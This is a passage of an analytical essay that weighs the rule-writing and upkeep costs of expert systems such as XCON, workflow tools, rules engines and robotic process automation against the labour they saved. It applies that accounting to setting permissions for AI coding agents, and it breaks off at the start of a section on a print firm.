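# Configuration and upkeep costs in earlier automation, and what they predict for AI agent permissions

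## What configuration costs and how to weigh it against the labour saved

Much office work consists of applying rules to cases, such as deciding whether an applicant qualifies for a loan, who has to sign off an invoice, or which parts an ordered computer needs. Since about 1980, organisations have handed some of this work to software that follows prewritten rules, including expert systems, workflow tools, business-rules engines and robotic process automation. Somebody has to write these rules, test them and keep them current, and the time this takes has to be subtracted from the time the software saves.

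AI agents raise the same issue. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools. For example, it might read a bug report, edit the code and run the tests. It doesn't need instructions for each step, but someone still has to decide what it may read, change, run and send, write those permissions in a form that software can enforce, and revise them when the work changes.

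The *configuration burden* is all the human work of writing, testing, approving, repairing and retiring the rules an automated system runs on. *Rule authoring* is writing the rules for the first time, including getting the knowledge from the people who have it. *Upkeep* is changing, repairing, testing, reviewing and removing rules after they go into use. Earlier automation gives mixed evidence on whether this burden cancels the gains. Some systems saved many times what they cost, organisations abandoned others for reasons that had little to do with cost, and many programmes never counted the hours spent or saved.

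### Four kinds of rule

An *expert system* is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. In 1984 Xerox began work on one called Pride, which helps engineers design the paper path inside copiers. One of its rules requires an idler roller wider than 50 mm to be more than 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drives it. A "knowledge engineer" writes such rules after interviewing specialists and watching them solve test cases. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) considered this an art that needs training, and did not expect specialists to do it themselves. For Pride, this work produced a document of over 20 closely typed pages, with more than 100 pages of appendices, before anyone wrote code. The labour that expert systems could save was skilled. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one called XCON to check computer orders.

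A *workflow tool* is software that routes work through a defined sequence of steps, people and programs. A typical rule might send any invoice above a certain sum to a second manager before payment. *The Workflow Reference Model* calls a set of such rules a process definition, which covers the steps, the person or program responsible for each, and the conditions for moving on. Hollingsworth wrote it in the mid-1990s for an industry body, the Workflow Management Coalition. He had in mind staff-intensive offices in insurance, banking, law and administration, where people spent their time passing documents along and working out who should get them next. Somebody has to analyse and model the process before the software can run it. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a trained end user often does this on current platforms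 by connecting ready-made blocks on a screen.

A *business-rules engine* is software that stores an organisation's decision rules apart from the program code and applies them to each case. The rules are often written as a table. In a payroll example from *Answer Set Programming for Flexible Payroll Management* (2024), one row gives every manager a holiday bonus, and another gives it to a worker only after more than three years with the company. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) uses a similar table to decide loan applications by salary and credit score. The Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto* says that rules should not sit inside processes or procedures at all. Keeping them separate is meant to let the people who know the business write the rules. A contribution to *LPOP* (2020), a collection on logic programming, describes this as a chance to "eliminate the middle man", meaning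 the programmer or knowledge engineer. These engines were therefore meant to reduce the work of configuration as well as replace the clerk's routine decisions.

*Robotic process automation* (RPA) uses scripts, called bots, that operate existing software through its screens as a clerk would. A rule in a bot is a step in a recording or flowchart, such as opening an email, copying the customer number, pasting it into the accounts system, or stopping if the field is empty. RPA is meant for what the trade calls swivel-chair work, in which a person takes data from one system, applies some rules and types the result into another. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) notes that building a bot can require little or no programming knowledge. In *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation*, Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch (2025)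 note that staff outside the IT department can build bots. They add that whoever records a bot tends to record the case where everything goes well, and so misses the *exceptions*, which are cases that the rules don't cover or handle wrongly and that a person must finish.

### Permission engineering

In all four technologies the rules specify how to do the task, whereas an agent's rules mostly limit what it may do, since the model works out the steps. *Permission engineering* is deciding, writing and maintaining what an AI agent may access and do. The meaning of "agent" is not settled, and Weber applies the word even to a component that only answers prompts, but permissions start to matter when a system has tools. The model can only produce text. When that text requests a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request using credentials it holds, so limits can be set in that software.

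Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix bugs in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent needs a token, which is a password for programs. GitHub's classic tokens open every repository (a project's code and its history) that the developer can open, and may never expire. The fine-grained tokens that GitHub (2022) introduced have over 50 separate permissions, and the developer sets each to no access, read, or read and write. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists the steps: choose an expiry date, the owner of the code, the repositories and then the permissions, after looking up which ones the agent's requests will need. GitHub advises selecting the fewest repositories and permissions that will work, in line with *least privilege*, the principle that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The bug-fixing agent probably needs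 one repository, with write access to the code and to pull requests (proposed changes that await review), and little else. Some organisations also require an administrator to approve the token, which can read only public material until then. The developer can add a justification to the approval request.

Doing this once is not much work, but it has to be repeated when the token expires, when the agent's job spreads to a second repository, or when the narrow token turns out not to support some feature. In the gu-log blog post *Permission Engineering*, a pseudonymous developer describes losing forty minutes in GitHub's settings over whether an assistant needed administrative access. The developer had given the existing token access to every repository, out of what they call laziness, but it still could not clear notifications, so they had to make another. This is one person's side project,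 so forty minutes can't be taken as an average.

Vendors can make some of the permission decisions themselves. GitHub's own coding agent can access only the repository where it is working, and it makes its changes on a separate branch, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. A company using the agent still has to decide where people may use it, because once an administrator turns it on, it is available in every repository that hasn't been opted out. A GitHub checklist for administrators adds further questions: which outside tools the agent can reach, which secrets it needs, what machines it runs on, and whether the company's existing rules will accidentally block it.

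Users add other permissions as they work. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can stop before running a command and show an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow or refuse that one action. If the person answers "don't ask again", Claude Code stores an *allow-rule*, which lets it take that type of action without asking. These rules need to be written with care. A ban always overrides a permission, so a ban on all commands for Amazon's cloud also blocks the one harmless command that somebody had allowed. A rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub will not match such a download if the agent puts an option before the address. Each time a rule fails to match in this way, someone has to answer another prompt or write another rule.

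Little of this is new in principle. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing, and a "prescript" as a rule that requires human judgement before access. Organisations have usually handled the workload for human staff with *role-based access control*, which grants access to each job role and so to the people who hold it. According to *Role Based Access Control*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, administrators who list access separately for each user incur high costs and make mistakes.

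### An account in hours

To compare the two sides we need a common unit, and hours of work per year will do. *Gross labour saved* is the hours of the old task that people no longer do, before anyone subtracts configuration work. *Net labour saved* is what is left after authoring, upkeep, exception handling and review:

> net labour saved = (cases × share handled without a person × time saved per case) − (authoring hours ÷ years of use) − (rules × churn × hours per change) − extra time on exceptions − testing and review

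*Rule churn* is the share of rules that people change, add or remove in a year. The exceptions term counts only *extra* time, which arises when a clerk must find out what the bot did and undo it before handling the case. A case that took the clerk 15 minutes before automation and still takes 15 minutes adds nothing to this term. Testing and review are part of upkeep, but they get a separate term because people check a running system even in a year when no rule changes. Time spent testing a single changed rule is included in the hours for that change.

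Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year. Its system completes 80% of them without a person and saves 15 minutes on each, for a gross saving of 2,000 hours a year. Writing the rules took 1,200 hours, or 300 hours a year over the four years they stay in use. There are 400 rules, half of them change each year, and each change takes 4 hours, which adds 800 hours a year. Exceptions, the 2,000 cases the system can't finish, take six extra minutes each, or 200 hours in total. Review takes another 150 hours. The net saving is 550 hours a year, a little over a quarter of the gross figure.

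The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If a change takes 8 hours instead of 4, the gain of 550 hours becomes a loss of 250, and the break-even point is 6.75 hours per change. The result is equally sensitive to the estimate of time saved. At 10 minutes per case instead of 15, the office loses about 117 hours a year, and even an honest observer could easily be five minutes out. If the system is used for only one year, it loses 350 hours. Some systems do have short lives, and Bobrow and colleagues describe a Xerox prototype for diagnosing faulty disks that lost its value when the company replaced the disk.

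This reasoning has a precedent in Alan Blackwell's attention investment model, which *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) summarises. In that model, a programmer automates a task if they expect it to save more attention than it takes, allowing for the risk that the automation fails. The paper raises the question of what happens when automating takes almost no effort. Language models that draft rules on request may well greatly reduce authoring time. In the invented example, though, eliminating authoring time would save 300 of the 1,450 hours. The other 1,150 go to changes, exceptions and review, which faster drafting does not remove by itself.

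*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) presents a business model for AI agents that shows how far gross and net savings can diverge. Its parameters are illustrative and describe no real company. Dividing the savings by the cost of running the language models alone gives a ratio of about 41, which the paper rejects as too easy to reach to be informative. The paper also counts the human roles and the governance platform as costs, and sets a threshold of 2.5 for the ratio of savings to that total.

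### Volume

Whether a system pays depends heavily on how many cases pass through the same rules. Authoring, rule changes and review cost the invented office 1,250 hours a year whether the cases are many or few. The saving grows with each case, and so does the time lost on exceptions. With everything else unchanged:

| Cases a year | Gross labour saved | Extra time on exceptions | Authoring, rule changes and review | Net labour saved |
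|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,250 | −1,070 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,250 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 16,750 |

The office breaks even at roughly 6,900 cases. At 1,000 cases, even a perfect system that left no exceptions would save only 250 hours, less than the yearly share of authoring time. At 100,000 cases, doubling the time each rule change takes would use up only 800 hours, under 5% of the office's net saving. The share of cases handled matters more at that volume. A fall from 80% to 70% would reduce the gross saving by 2,500 hours and add 1,000 hours of work on exceptions.

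Practitioners seem to know this. In the literature that *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) reviewed, authors most often name high volume as the criterion for choosing a process to automate. The same holds for software testing, where scripts click through a program in place of a human tester. *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Tools* (2019) found that the payback time depended strongly on how often people would otherwise have run the tests by hand. Tests that people ran only once a month did not reach payback within the study period.

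The table makes large systems look somewhat better than they are, because a process with more cases usually has more variants and so needs more rules. Reviewers who check a sample of cases will also have more to read. For agent permissions, least privilege favours many narrow grants, each serving a few tasks, over one broad grant that could serve them all. In effect, it splits a high-volume rule set into low-volume ones. The developer at gu-log complains about needing ten tokens for ten tasks, and GitHub limits each person to 50 fine-grained tokens and directs anyone who needs more to a different mechanism.

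### What hours leave out

The account leaves out the harm that errors do. If a bot pays the wrong supplier, the hour a clerk spends recovering the money counts as exception time, but money that is never recovered does not count at all. This omission is serious for permissions, because a narrow permission is meant to prevent a rare and possibly very large loss. If only hours counted, the best policy would nearly always be to let the agent do anything. A set of permissions can therefore be unsafe despite a positive net figure, or worthwhile despite a negative one.

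Comparing configuration costs with labour saved also leaves out quality and speed. XCON's faster and more accurate orders were worth money to its owner beyond any hours saved, since customers paid for machines only once they worked. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (2016) notes that its own cost curves leave out better software and quicker diagnosis of faults. One could price these benefits and add them, but the sources seldom give prices, and a guess large enough to matter would determine the result before anyone had counted the labour.

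An hour of work also costs more for some staff than for others. In the invented example, the office saves 1,650 hours of clerks' time after exceptions and review, but spends 1,100 hours writing and changing rules. If rule writers cost more than one and a half times as much per hour as clerks, the office loses money even though it saves 550 hours of labour overall.

TheSavings and the added work also fall on different people. The department that handled the cases gets its 2,000 hours back, while the 1,100 hours of rule work may fall to an IT team with a separate budget. The remaining clerks get the exceptions, which are likely to be the awkward cases. With agents, a developer may finish sooner because an administrator spent the morning reviewing token requests. Such work is easy to overlook because, as gu-log complains, nothing happens when someone has set permissions well, and the boss sees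 an afternoon of fiddling with settings. A manager who counts only one department's hours can report the gross saving in good faith.

### What the evidence can establish

Few studies measure all the costs and savings. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* set out to measure development and upkeep costs but had to rely on estimates, because industrial projects almost never have exact, reliable cost data. *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Tools* adds that uncertainty about upkeep grows the further ahead one predicts. The size of a claimed saving is therefore less informative than the method used to calculate it.

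Companies and vendors mostly report gross figures, such as the number of cases, the share automated and the minutes saved. We should take these reports seriously, because companies and vendors are in a position to know the numbers, and a large enough gross saving can make the upkeep irrelevant. But the reports can rarely establish a typical result, since firms have little reason to publicise the systems they abandoned. Some claims are also second-hand. Bobrow and colleagues preface their report that XCON repaid its development cost every few months with "We are told". Follow-up surveys partly correct for the underreporting of abandoned systems by finding out which systems are still running and why the others stopped. This gives some evidence of how many years systems stay in use, though respondents answer from memory.

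Auditors can demand the records behind a claimed saving, as they did for the US General Services Administration's bots. If those records do not exist, the claim is unsupported, though there may still have been a saving.

Workplace observation is strongest on exceptions. A researcher who sits beside the staff sees workarounds that no time sheet records, and who does them. However, we cannot tell from a few offices how common such work is elsewhere, and an observer who stays for weeks learns little about churn over years.

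Usage records can cover thousands of users and give good counts of rules, changes and prompts, but they seldom show how long a person spent on them or whether that person was paying attention. For instance, approval rates for agent actions do not by themselves show whether people considered each request or approved it out of habit.

A controlled experiment comes closest to showing cause, because people do comparable tasks with and without the system, or under different permission settings. It can give a credible figure for the time saved per case or the errors that a person lets through. But experiments usually end before the rules go out of date, so they don't measure the cost of changing the rules, which is the largest cost in the invented example.

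## Expert systems: company histories and follow-up surveys

XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, has one of the fullest cost records of any early expert system, though most of that record comes from people who built or maintained it. Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. The first model XCON handled, the VAX-11/780 minicomputer, had about 400 supported parts, and a typical order contained about 90. Staff called technical editors checked orders for missing or incompatible parts and gave the assembly plant instructions for building the machine. This work had become a bottleneck, and several attempts by Digital to write a conventional program for it had failed.

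### Writing the rules

In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes writing XCON at Carnegie Mellon University, starting in December 1978. His first version had about 250 rules, took about three person-months and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have about a third. By September 1979 XCON had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

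He got the extra rules by running orders through the program and having Digital's configuration experts correct the results. Discussing one mistake usually gave him several rules, one to fix it and others for related situations the expert thought of during the discussion. Asking the experts directly was less reliable. They wrongly assured him that he had heard everything there was to know about two of the subtasks, so he wrote those as ordinary code.

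In October and November 1979, Digital tested the program on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48. That adds up to nearly 350 person-hours if all six worked on every order. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980.

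McDermott estimates that the work up to this point took somewhat less than a person-year. XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Writing the initial rules therefore took about a minute and a half per order. If the work had stopped there, the effort of setting up the system would clearly not have erased the gains.

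### Keeping the rules current

Polit, who joined Digital from a university, gives an insider's account in *R1 And Beyond*. Digital found that it could not simply run R1 as Carnegie Mellon had delivered it. The company also had to correct and extend the rules, which took people who knew how to get knowledge from experts and how to program in rules. Most of the engineers Digital assigned to the job were new to AI, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over maintenance.

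Digital planned a group of 12 for the first year: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the rules, and three to work out how the plants and sales offices could use the program. McDermott reports that the rule maintainers each took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language he was using by then. For five people, that is about 15 person-months, more than it had taken to write the program.

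From May to December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders XCON configured, although people at Digital had expected it to be getting at least 90% right by then. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and complaints about configurations that were in fact correct. Wrong or missing rules therefore led to reports on roughly 16% of orders. An engineer had to investigate a nonexistent problem on another 8% or so.

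Other changes came from learning how the plants worked. When an order lacked a necessary part, XCON added it, as its designers had intended. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the program less useful. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant built what it could while it asked the customer about the rest. McDermott and two colleagues changed XCON to configure incomplete orders twice, with and without the missing parts. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 rules.

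Between June and December 1980 the program grew from about 500 rules to about 850. Only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps found through problem reports. Another 100 handled customers' special requirements, and another 100 planned where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room. Most of the growth therefore added new functions, and it would be unfair to count it all as upkeep of the old ones.

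The starting figure of 500 rules is lower than the previous year's 750 because McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten the program, which took about four person-months. They found about 150 rules that were redundant or could be replaced with simpler, more general ones, and they cut others that the new language made unnecessary. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to leave a convoluted set of rules, and he expected XCON to need rewriting more than once.

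The counts for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which takes them from a retrospective that McDermott wrote with Judith Bachant of Digital. The last count in the table comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which also reports that about half of the rules changed every year.

| Date | Rules | Source |
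|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| When Digital took over maintenance | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983, from a conference talk | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, cites McDermott's 1984 work as reporting that about eight people worked full time collecting and encoding new knowledge. At 2,000 hours each, that is 16,000 hours a year. If half of the 3,300 rules of late 1983 changed in a year, each change took a little under ten hours.

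That estimate is rough. The churn figure dates from 1987 and the staff figure from about 1984. The eight people may have spent part of their time on component descriptions, of which there were 5,500 by late 1983, so the hours per rule could be lower. The count of eight may also leave out people who tested the changes, and including them would raise the estimate. Ten hours is still a lot, since the invented office used earlier to illustrate net labour saved stopped breaking even at 6.75 hours per change.

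Digital also had to pay to train maintainers. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second expert system, XSEL, which helped sales staff put orders together, so the company set up a formal programme to train more people. Training took about a year per person, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and he had watched the company learn this from experience.

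### Why a rule change was slow

A single XCON rule is easy enough to read. One that McDermott prints in English covers fitting circuit modules into a cabinet. It applies when the program has chosen a multiplexer, a kind of module, and found enough free slots for it. The program then checks whether there is also panel space for it.

The text of a rule does not show what happens before or after it. In OPS5, all the rules read and write one shared store of facts, called working memory. On each cycle, the interpreter finds every rule whose conditions match the current facts, picks one, and carries out its actions, which add, change or delete facts. The rule about multiplexers can apply only after other rules have recorded the chosen module and the free slots, and a maintainer has to search for those rules. The sequence in which rules apply is not written in the program. It depends on the data,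 so it differs from one customer's order to the next.

When several rules match at once, the interpreter has to choose between them. XCON relied heavily on running the more specific rule first, meaning the one that matches all the facts another rule matches and some more besides. This makes it easy to add an exception without editing the general rule, but also easy to disable a rule by accident. Suppose a general rule puts each module in the next free slot, and someone adds a rule for a new module that belongs elsewhere. If the new rule's conditions are slightly too broad, it will take over some modules that the old rule used to place correctly, even though nobody has changed the old rule.

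*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) examines the problem in another OPS5 program, which turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters that scheduling software needed. Eight months after the program went into operation, its main developer handed it to a colleague who had had little to do with it.

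One rule in the Hubble program records pairs of exposures that the telescope might be able to merge. Other rules look for these records, for instance to delete a pair whose exposures use different apertures. If the new maintainer adds another rule that deletes pairs, every rule that looks for them may find nothing to act on, so the maintainer has to track down all of those rules. The developer grouped the rules into files by function, which helps in finding examples to copy but does not help much in working out how a change will affect a later stage, because the rules for that stage are in another file.

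Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed software that would map which rules feed which, but they had not yet built it. They also suggested measuring how entangled a program is by dividing the number of links between rules by the square of the number of rules. Larger programs are harder to maintain because the number of possible links grows with that square, from about 560,000 with 750 rules to over 38 million with 6,200. XCON had only a fraction of these links because its rules were grouped by subtask. But if that fraction stayed the same, the links grew 68-fold while the rules grew eightfold.

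New products added to the work. Course notes from the University of Auckland translate an XCON rule about fitting options into containers, and one of its conditions is that the computer is not one of five named VAX models. When Digital launched another large VAX, somebody presumably had to decide whether to add it to this list and any others like it, which is hard without knowing why the five models are there. Yen, Juang and MacGregor write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that one of the major problems with large rule-based systems is that rule writers usually do not specify what function a rule performs, so other people struggle to understand and modify it.

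McDermott's own experience had been much better. He reported in 1981 that he and his colleagues had added whole new functions with almost no change to the existing rules. Soloway and colleagues wrote in 1987 that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. I see no conflict between the two reports.

McDermott was extending a program of about 500 rules that he had written and just tidied up, while the later maintainers had 6,200 rules written by many people.

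Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. The name stands for "R1's implicit made explicit"; R1 was McDermott's name for XCON. Soloway and colleagues, including Bachant, who worked for Digital, assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain. Digital was still writing it at the time, so their assessment is a forecast and cannot show that upkeep fell. The Middlesex notes describe the rewriting XCON needed as expensive.

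### What Digital saved

The Middlesex notes cite a 1986 estimate that XCON was saving Digital $25 million a year. The Auckland notes give a figure of about $40 million, which Digital "asserted", and put the cost of the system at many millions. These are the company's own estimates. Barker and O'Connor (1989), who look back on a decade of such systems in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, were also members of the Digital team that built them.

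Weitz gives an example of how people at Digital made such estimates. In the mid-1980s a team at the company's repair centre in the Netherlands proposed an expert system for diagnosing faulty circuit boards. They used a simple model to estimate the saving on stocks of boards, and varied its inputs to see how much the estimate changed. For the other benefits, such as faster diagnosis and shorter training, they proposed percentages based on their own judgement and did not convert them into dollars. The team included the two engineers who would build the system. XCON's figures may well have been more reliable, since XCON was already running and Digital could look back at real orders, but benefits estimated by the people responsible for a system are probably overstated.

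Suppose each maintainer cost Digital 100,000 dollars a year, including overheads. Eight maintainers would then have cost 800,000 dollars, compared with an estimated saving of 25 million. Even a tenth of that saving would have paid for 25 maintainers. So on the staff numbers available, upkeep cost far less than the system saved, unless the estimate was about thirty times too high or the rewriting cost far more than anyone has suggested.

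The result is quite different when measured in hours. If XCON processed 80,000 orders between 1980 and 1986, it averaged roughly 12,000 a year. With eight maintainers working a total of 16,000 hours a year, XCON had to save the technical editors more than 80 minutes per order to reduce labour overall. With 12 maintainers, the break-even point is two hours. The experts who tested the program needed about an hour to check a configuration, so savings of this size are possible but far from certain. Some of the editors' work also remained. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams, and according to KubeDojo's history, other former editors also reviewed its output.

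The claimed saving is also too large to have come from editors' time alone. Dividing 25 million dollars by 12,000 orders gives about 2,000 dollars per order, or 40 hours of work at 50 dollars an hour. Editors are unlikely to have spent a week configuring each computer. Digital probably handled more orders in 1986 than in an average year, but even at three times the volume, the saving would be about 14 hours per order. Most of the money must have come from elsewhere, probably from fewer wrong or missing parts and faster delivery. XCON could therefore have been an excellent investment for Digital even if it saved little or no net labour in configuration.

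Bobrow and colleagues passed on a report that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. If development means the first writing of the rules, that cost covers only the cheapest part of the work.

### Letting specialists write the exceptions

Digital's later projects planned for upkeep sooner. The Dutch team faced over 500 types of circuit board, each with 150 to 250 components, and new ones kept arriving. The team decided to start with boards from a stable, well-known computer and aimed to help with only 30% to 50% of faults. After each use, the system sent the team a report with a rating of its performance, and the technician could add comments. The team also suggested that technicians might take over some of the updating, partly out of concern that the system would make their work less skilled.

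Weitz points out that nobody can update an expert system just by adding knowledge, because someone who knows how the system works inside has to test how the new rules affect the old ones. Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia designed a method called *ripple-down rules* to get around this problem. Pathology laboratories use it to add comments to test results for the doctors who ordered the tests.

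Suppose a rule adds the comment "probably an underactive thyroid" when a certain hormone level is high. A pathologist sees this comment on the report of a patient who already takes thyroid medication, for whom a better comment would be that the dose may be too low. The pathologist enters the new comment, and the program displays the earlier case that led someone to write the original rule. The pathologist then picks a feature that distinguishes the two cases, in this example the medication. The program stores the new rule as an exception to the old one and consults it only when the old one applies, so the exception cannot change the comments on cases the old rule doesn't cover. The pathologist does not have to edit the old rule or know what the other rules do.

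Adding rules to PEIRS, a system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, took far less time than maintaining XCON. PEIRS grew to about 2,000 rules over about four years in the early 1990s, and pathologists took roughly three minutes to add each one. That is about 100 hours of rule writing in all, compared with the 16,000 hours a year that XCON's maintainers worked. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton and colleagues reported that one laboratory had added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its system interpreted six million cases. At three minutes a rule, the work would take about 800 hours, or about half a second per case.

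Some of the difference comes from the task rather than the method. A comment on one patient's blood test does not affect the next patient's comment, whereas in a computer the position of one module limits where the others can go. The three minutes also cover only the work done after the pathologist notices a mistake, not the time spent reading reports that turn out to be correct. Leaving that time out is reasonable if pathologists would read the reports anyway, but in another workplace the reading could take longer than adding the rules. And because each exception applies in only one place, a specialist may have to enter the same knowledge several times. Compton helped to invent the method, so these too are insiders' figures. But even if the true time were ten times longer, it would be half an hour per rule. The method shows that specialists can maintain thousands of rules themselves, provided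 that the software limits what each new rule can affect. Business-rules engines later promised business staff the same ability.

### Small systems in British companies

Most expert systems were much smaller than XCON. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed companies including British Gas, Shell UK and Unilever for *Expert systems in UK business*, which updated a 1984 report. The average project team had two or three people, and a typical system took between three person-months and two person-years to build, excluding maintenance. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins considered maintenance a serious responsibility, but far less onerous than for large programs in COBOL, the usual language for business software at the time.

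British Telecom's system for repairing office telephones had 270 rules and ran on a personal computer. An engineer who had never built an expert system before spent 14 weeks building it. The expert spent less than ten days on it, and a second engineer less than four. The total was about 84 working days, or a little over two hours per rule. Three repair centres were using the system, and at one of them an engineer who was not an expert used it to repair circuit boards without asking the experts for help.

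British Gas used a system called CORPS to predict how long the tubing in a gas well would last before it corroded. CORPS cut the calculation from half a day of an expert's time to a few minutes. If it took three person-months to build, the low end of the survey's range, it would have needed about 120 uses to save that much time. The company did not report how often the expert used it. Some of those uses would also have been new work, because the faster answers encouraged design teams to ask about alternatives they would not have bothered the expert with before.

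The finding on upkeep is believable for systems like these, but there are two reasons not to generalize it. First, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins were comparing small programs with large ones. A program of 270 rules has about 73,000 possible links between rules, against XCON's 38 million, so it should need less upkeep whatever the technology. Second, they found that companies avoided projects where the expert's knowledge was hard to put into words, because there were always easier tasks to automate. The survey therefore covers the cases where rules work best.

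The systems were also new, and companies still had little experience of running them. XCON, too, had seemed easy to extend in its first year of use.

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called their selection of companies arbitrary. They left out all the banks and acknowledged that companies talked most readily about their simplest systems. Their judgement on upkeep is an impression from interviews, because confidentiality ruled out a quantitative analysis. Companies also revealed less about a project the closer it came to giving them a profitable advantage. The survey may therefore have missed some of the most profitable systems as well as the large ones that were hardest to maintain, and these omissions may bias its findings in opposite directions.

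### Which systems lasted

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) comes closer than XCON's history or the British survey to showing what became of expert systems in general. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected detailed information on each system. By 1992 most of them had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, but about a third were still thriving.

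If the losses were steady, about a fifth of the systems fell out of use each year, and systems in the 1987 catalogue remained in use for an average of about four and a half more years. That is close to the four years over which the invented office spread its authoring hours. But many systems must have stopped being used within a year or two, which leaves little time to make up for even a few months of rule writing.

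Gill's analysis suggests that the systems were short-lived mostly because users did not accept them, developers left, the move from development to maintenance was difficult, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because the systems missed technical or economic targets. This is evidence against the idea that upkeep usually grew until it cancelled out the savings. If it had, more of them should have failed on economic grounds.

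But upkeep can still be to blame when a system never exceeded its budget. If the only person who understands the rules leaves, the system can go out of date. Its owner will remember a staffing problem, although the underlying problem is that a replacement would need months to learn the rules. Digital avoided this by paying for a group of 12 and about a year's training for each new maintainer. A British team of two or three could hardly do the same, and D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warn that such teams were vulnerable to one person falling ill or leaving. A company that could hire and train a successor but decides against it has arguably judged that upkeep isn't worth the cost, even if it blames staffing in a telephone interview.

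Other failures seem to have had little to do with cost. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins report that projects tended to wither soon after they lost the support of a particular local manager, often because the manager had moved to another job. Their interviewees named this as the chief reason some large developments had failed. Cheaper rules would not have helped, and the pattern matches the shifting priorities in Gill's results.

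Gill's sample skews the survival rate in both directions. A catalogue of commercial applications leaves out most of the prototypes that never reached users, so probably less than a third of all projects lasted. Systems that had disappeared without trace were also harder to find by telephone. But the catalogue could not list systems that companies kept secret, and the British survey suggests that these included some of the most profitable.

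The reasons for disuse are less certain than the survival rate. People generally know whether a system is still running, but explaining why it stopped is harder, and anyone who worked on it has a motive to blame management rather than the program. It is also unclear how many people could have known whether their system had paid for itself. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, observed that little research had evaluated how such systems affected the performance of the organisations using them. If companies were no better at measuring this than researchers, many of the reports that a system had met its economic objectives were based on estimates.

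## Workflow tools: observation in workplaces and analysis of shared workflows

Most of the evidence on expert systems comes from people who built or managed them, but in the 1990s several researchers went into workplaces and watched staff deal with the rules in workflow tools.

In a workflow tool, a program called the engine applies the process definition. When someone finishes a step, the engine checks the conditions for moving on and puts the case in the next person's queue. Grinter (2000) explains in *Workflow Systems* that to produce a definition, somebody has to divide the work into activities, documents and roles and specify how these relate, for example that a document can't move on until it is complete. On current platforms, according to Weber, an event or a schedule typically starts a workflow, which then runs unattended except at checkpoints where a person inspects the results.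 Exceptions need a separate path, such as a queue for a supervisor, and the designer has to guess what will end up there.

Suppose a supplier of medical equipment releases an order to its warehouse only after a clerk has entered the customer's purchase order number. A hospital phones for a pump it needs that night, but its purchasing office is closed until morning. The supplier could add a route for urgent orders without a number. Somebody would have to decide who may authorise such orders and what happens if the number never arrives, and then test the new route. The clerk could instead type 9999 into the field and correct the invoice later. If the change takes six hours and the workaround takes ten minutes, including the correction, the change saves time only after 36 such orders. The clerk who types 9999 may be making a sensible choice, although the company's records are wrong until someone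 fixes them.

Workarounds like this can become a regular part of the job. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied order handling at a large company, where staff routinely corrected the computer's choice of plant before it forwarded an order. They also cite engineers elsewhere who had learned to enter wrong parameters because these gave the right results. Strong and Miller expect such work to increase if the company changes and nobody updates the rules. Upkeep and exception handling are therefore partly substitutes, and a company that cuts its upkeep budget may be moving the hours to clerks without counting them.

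### The print firm

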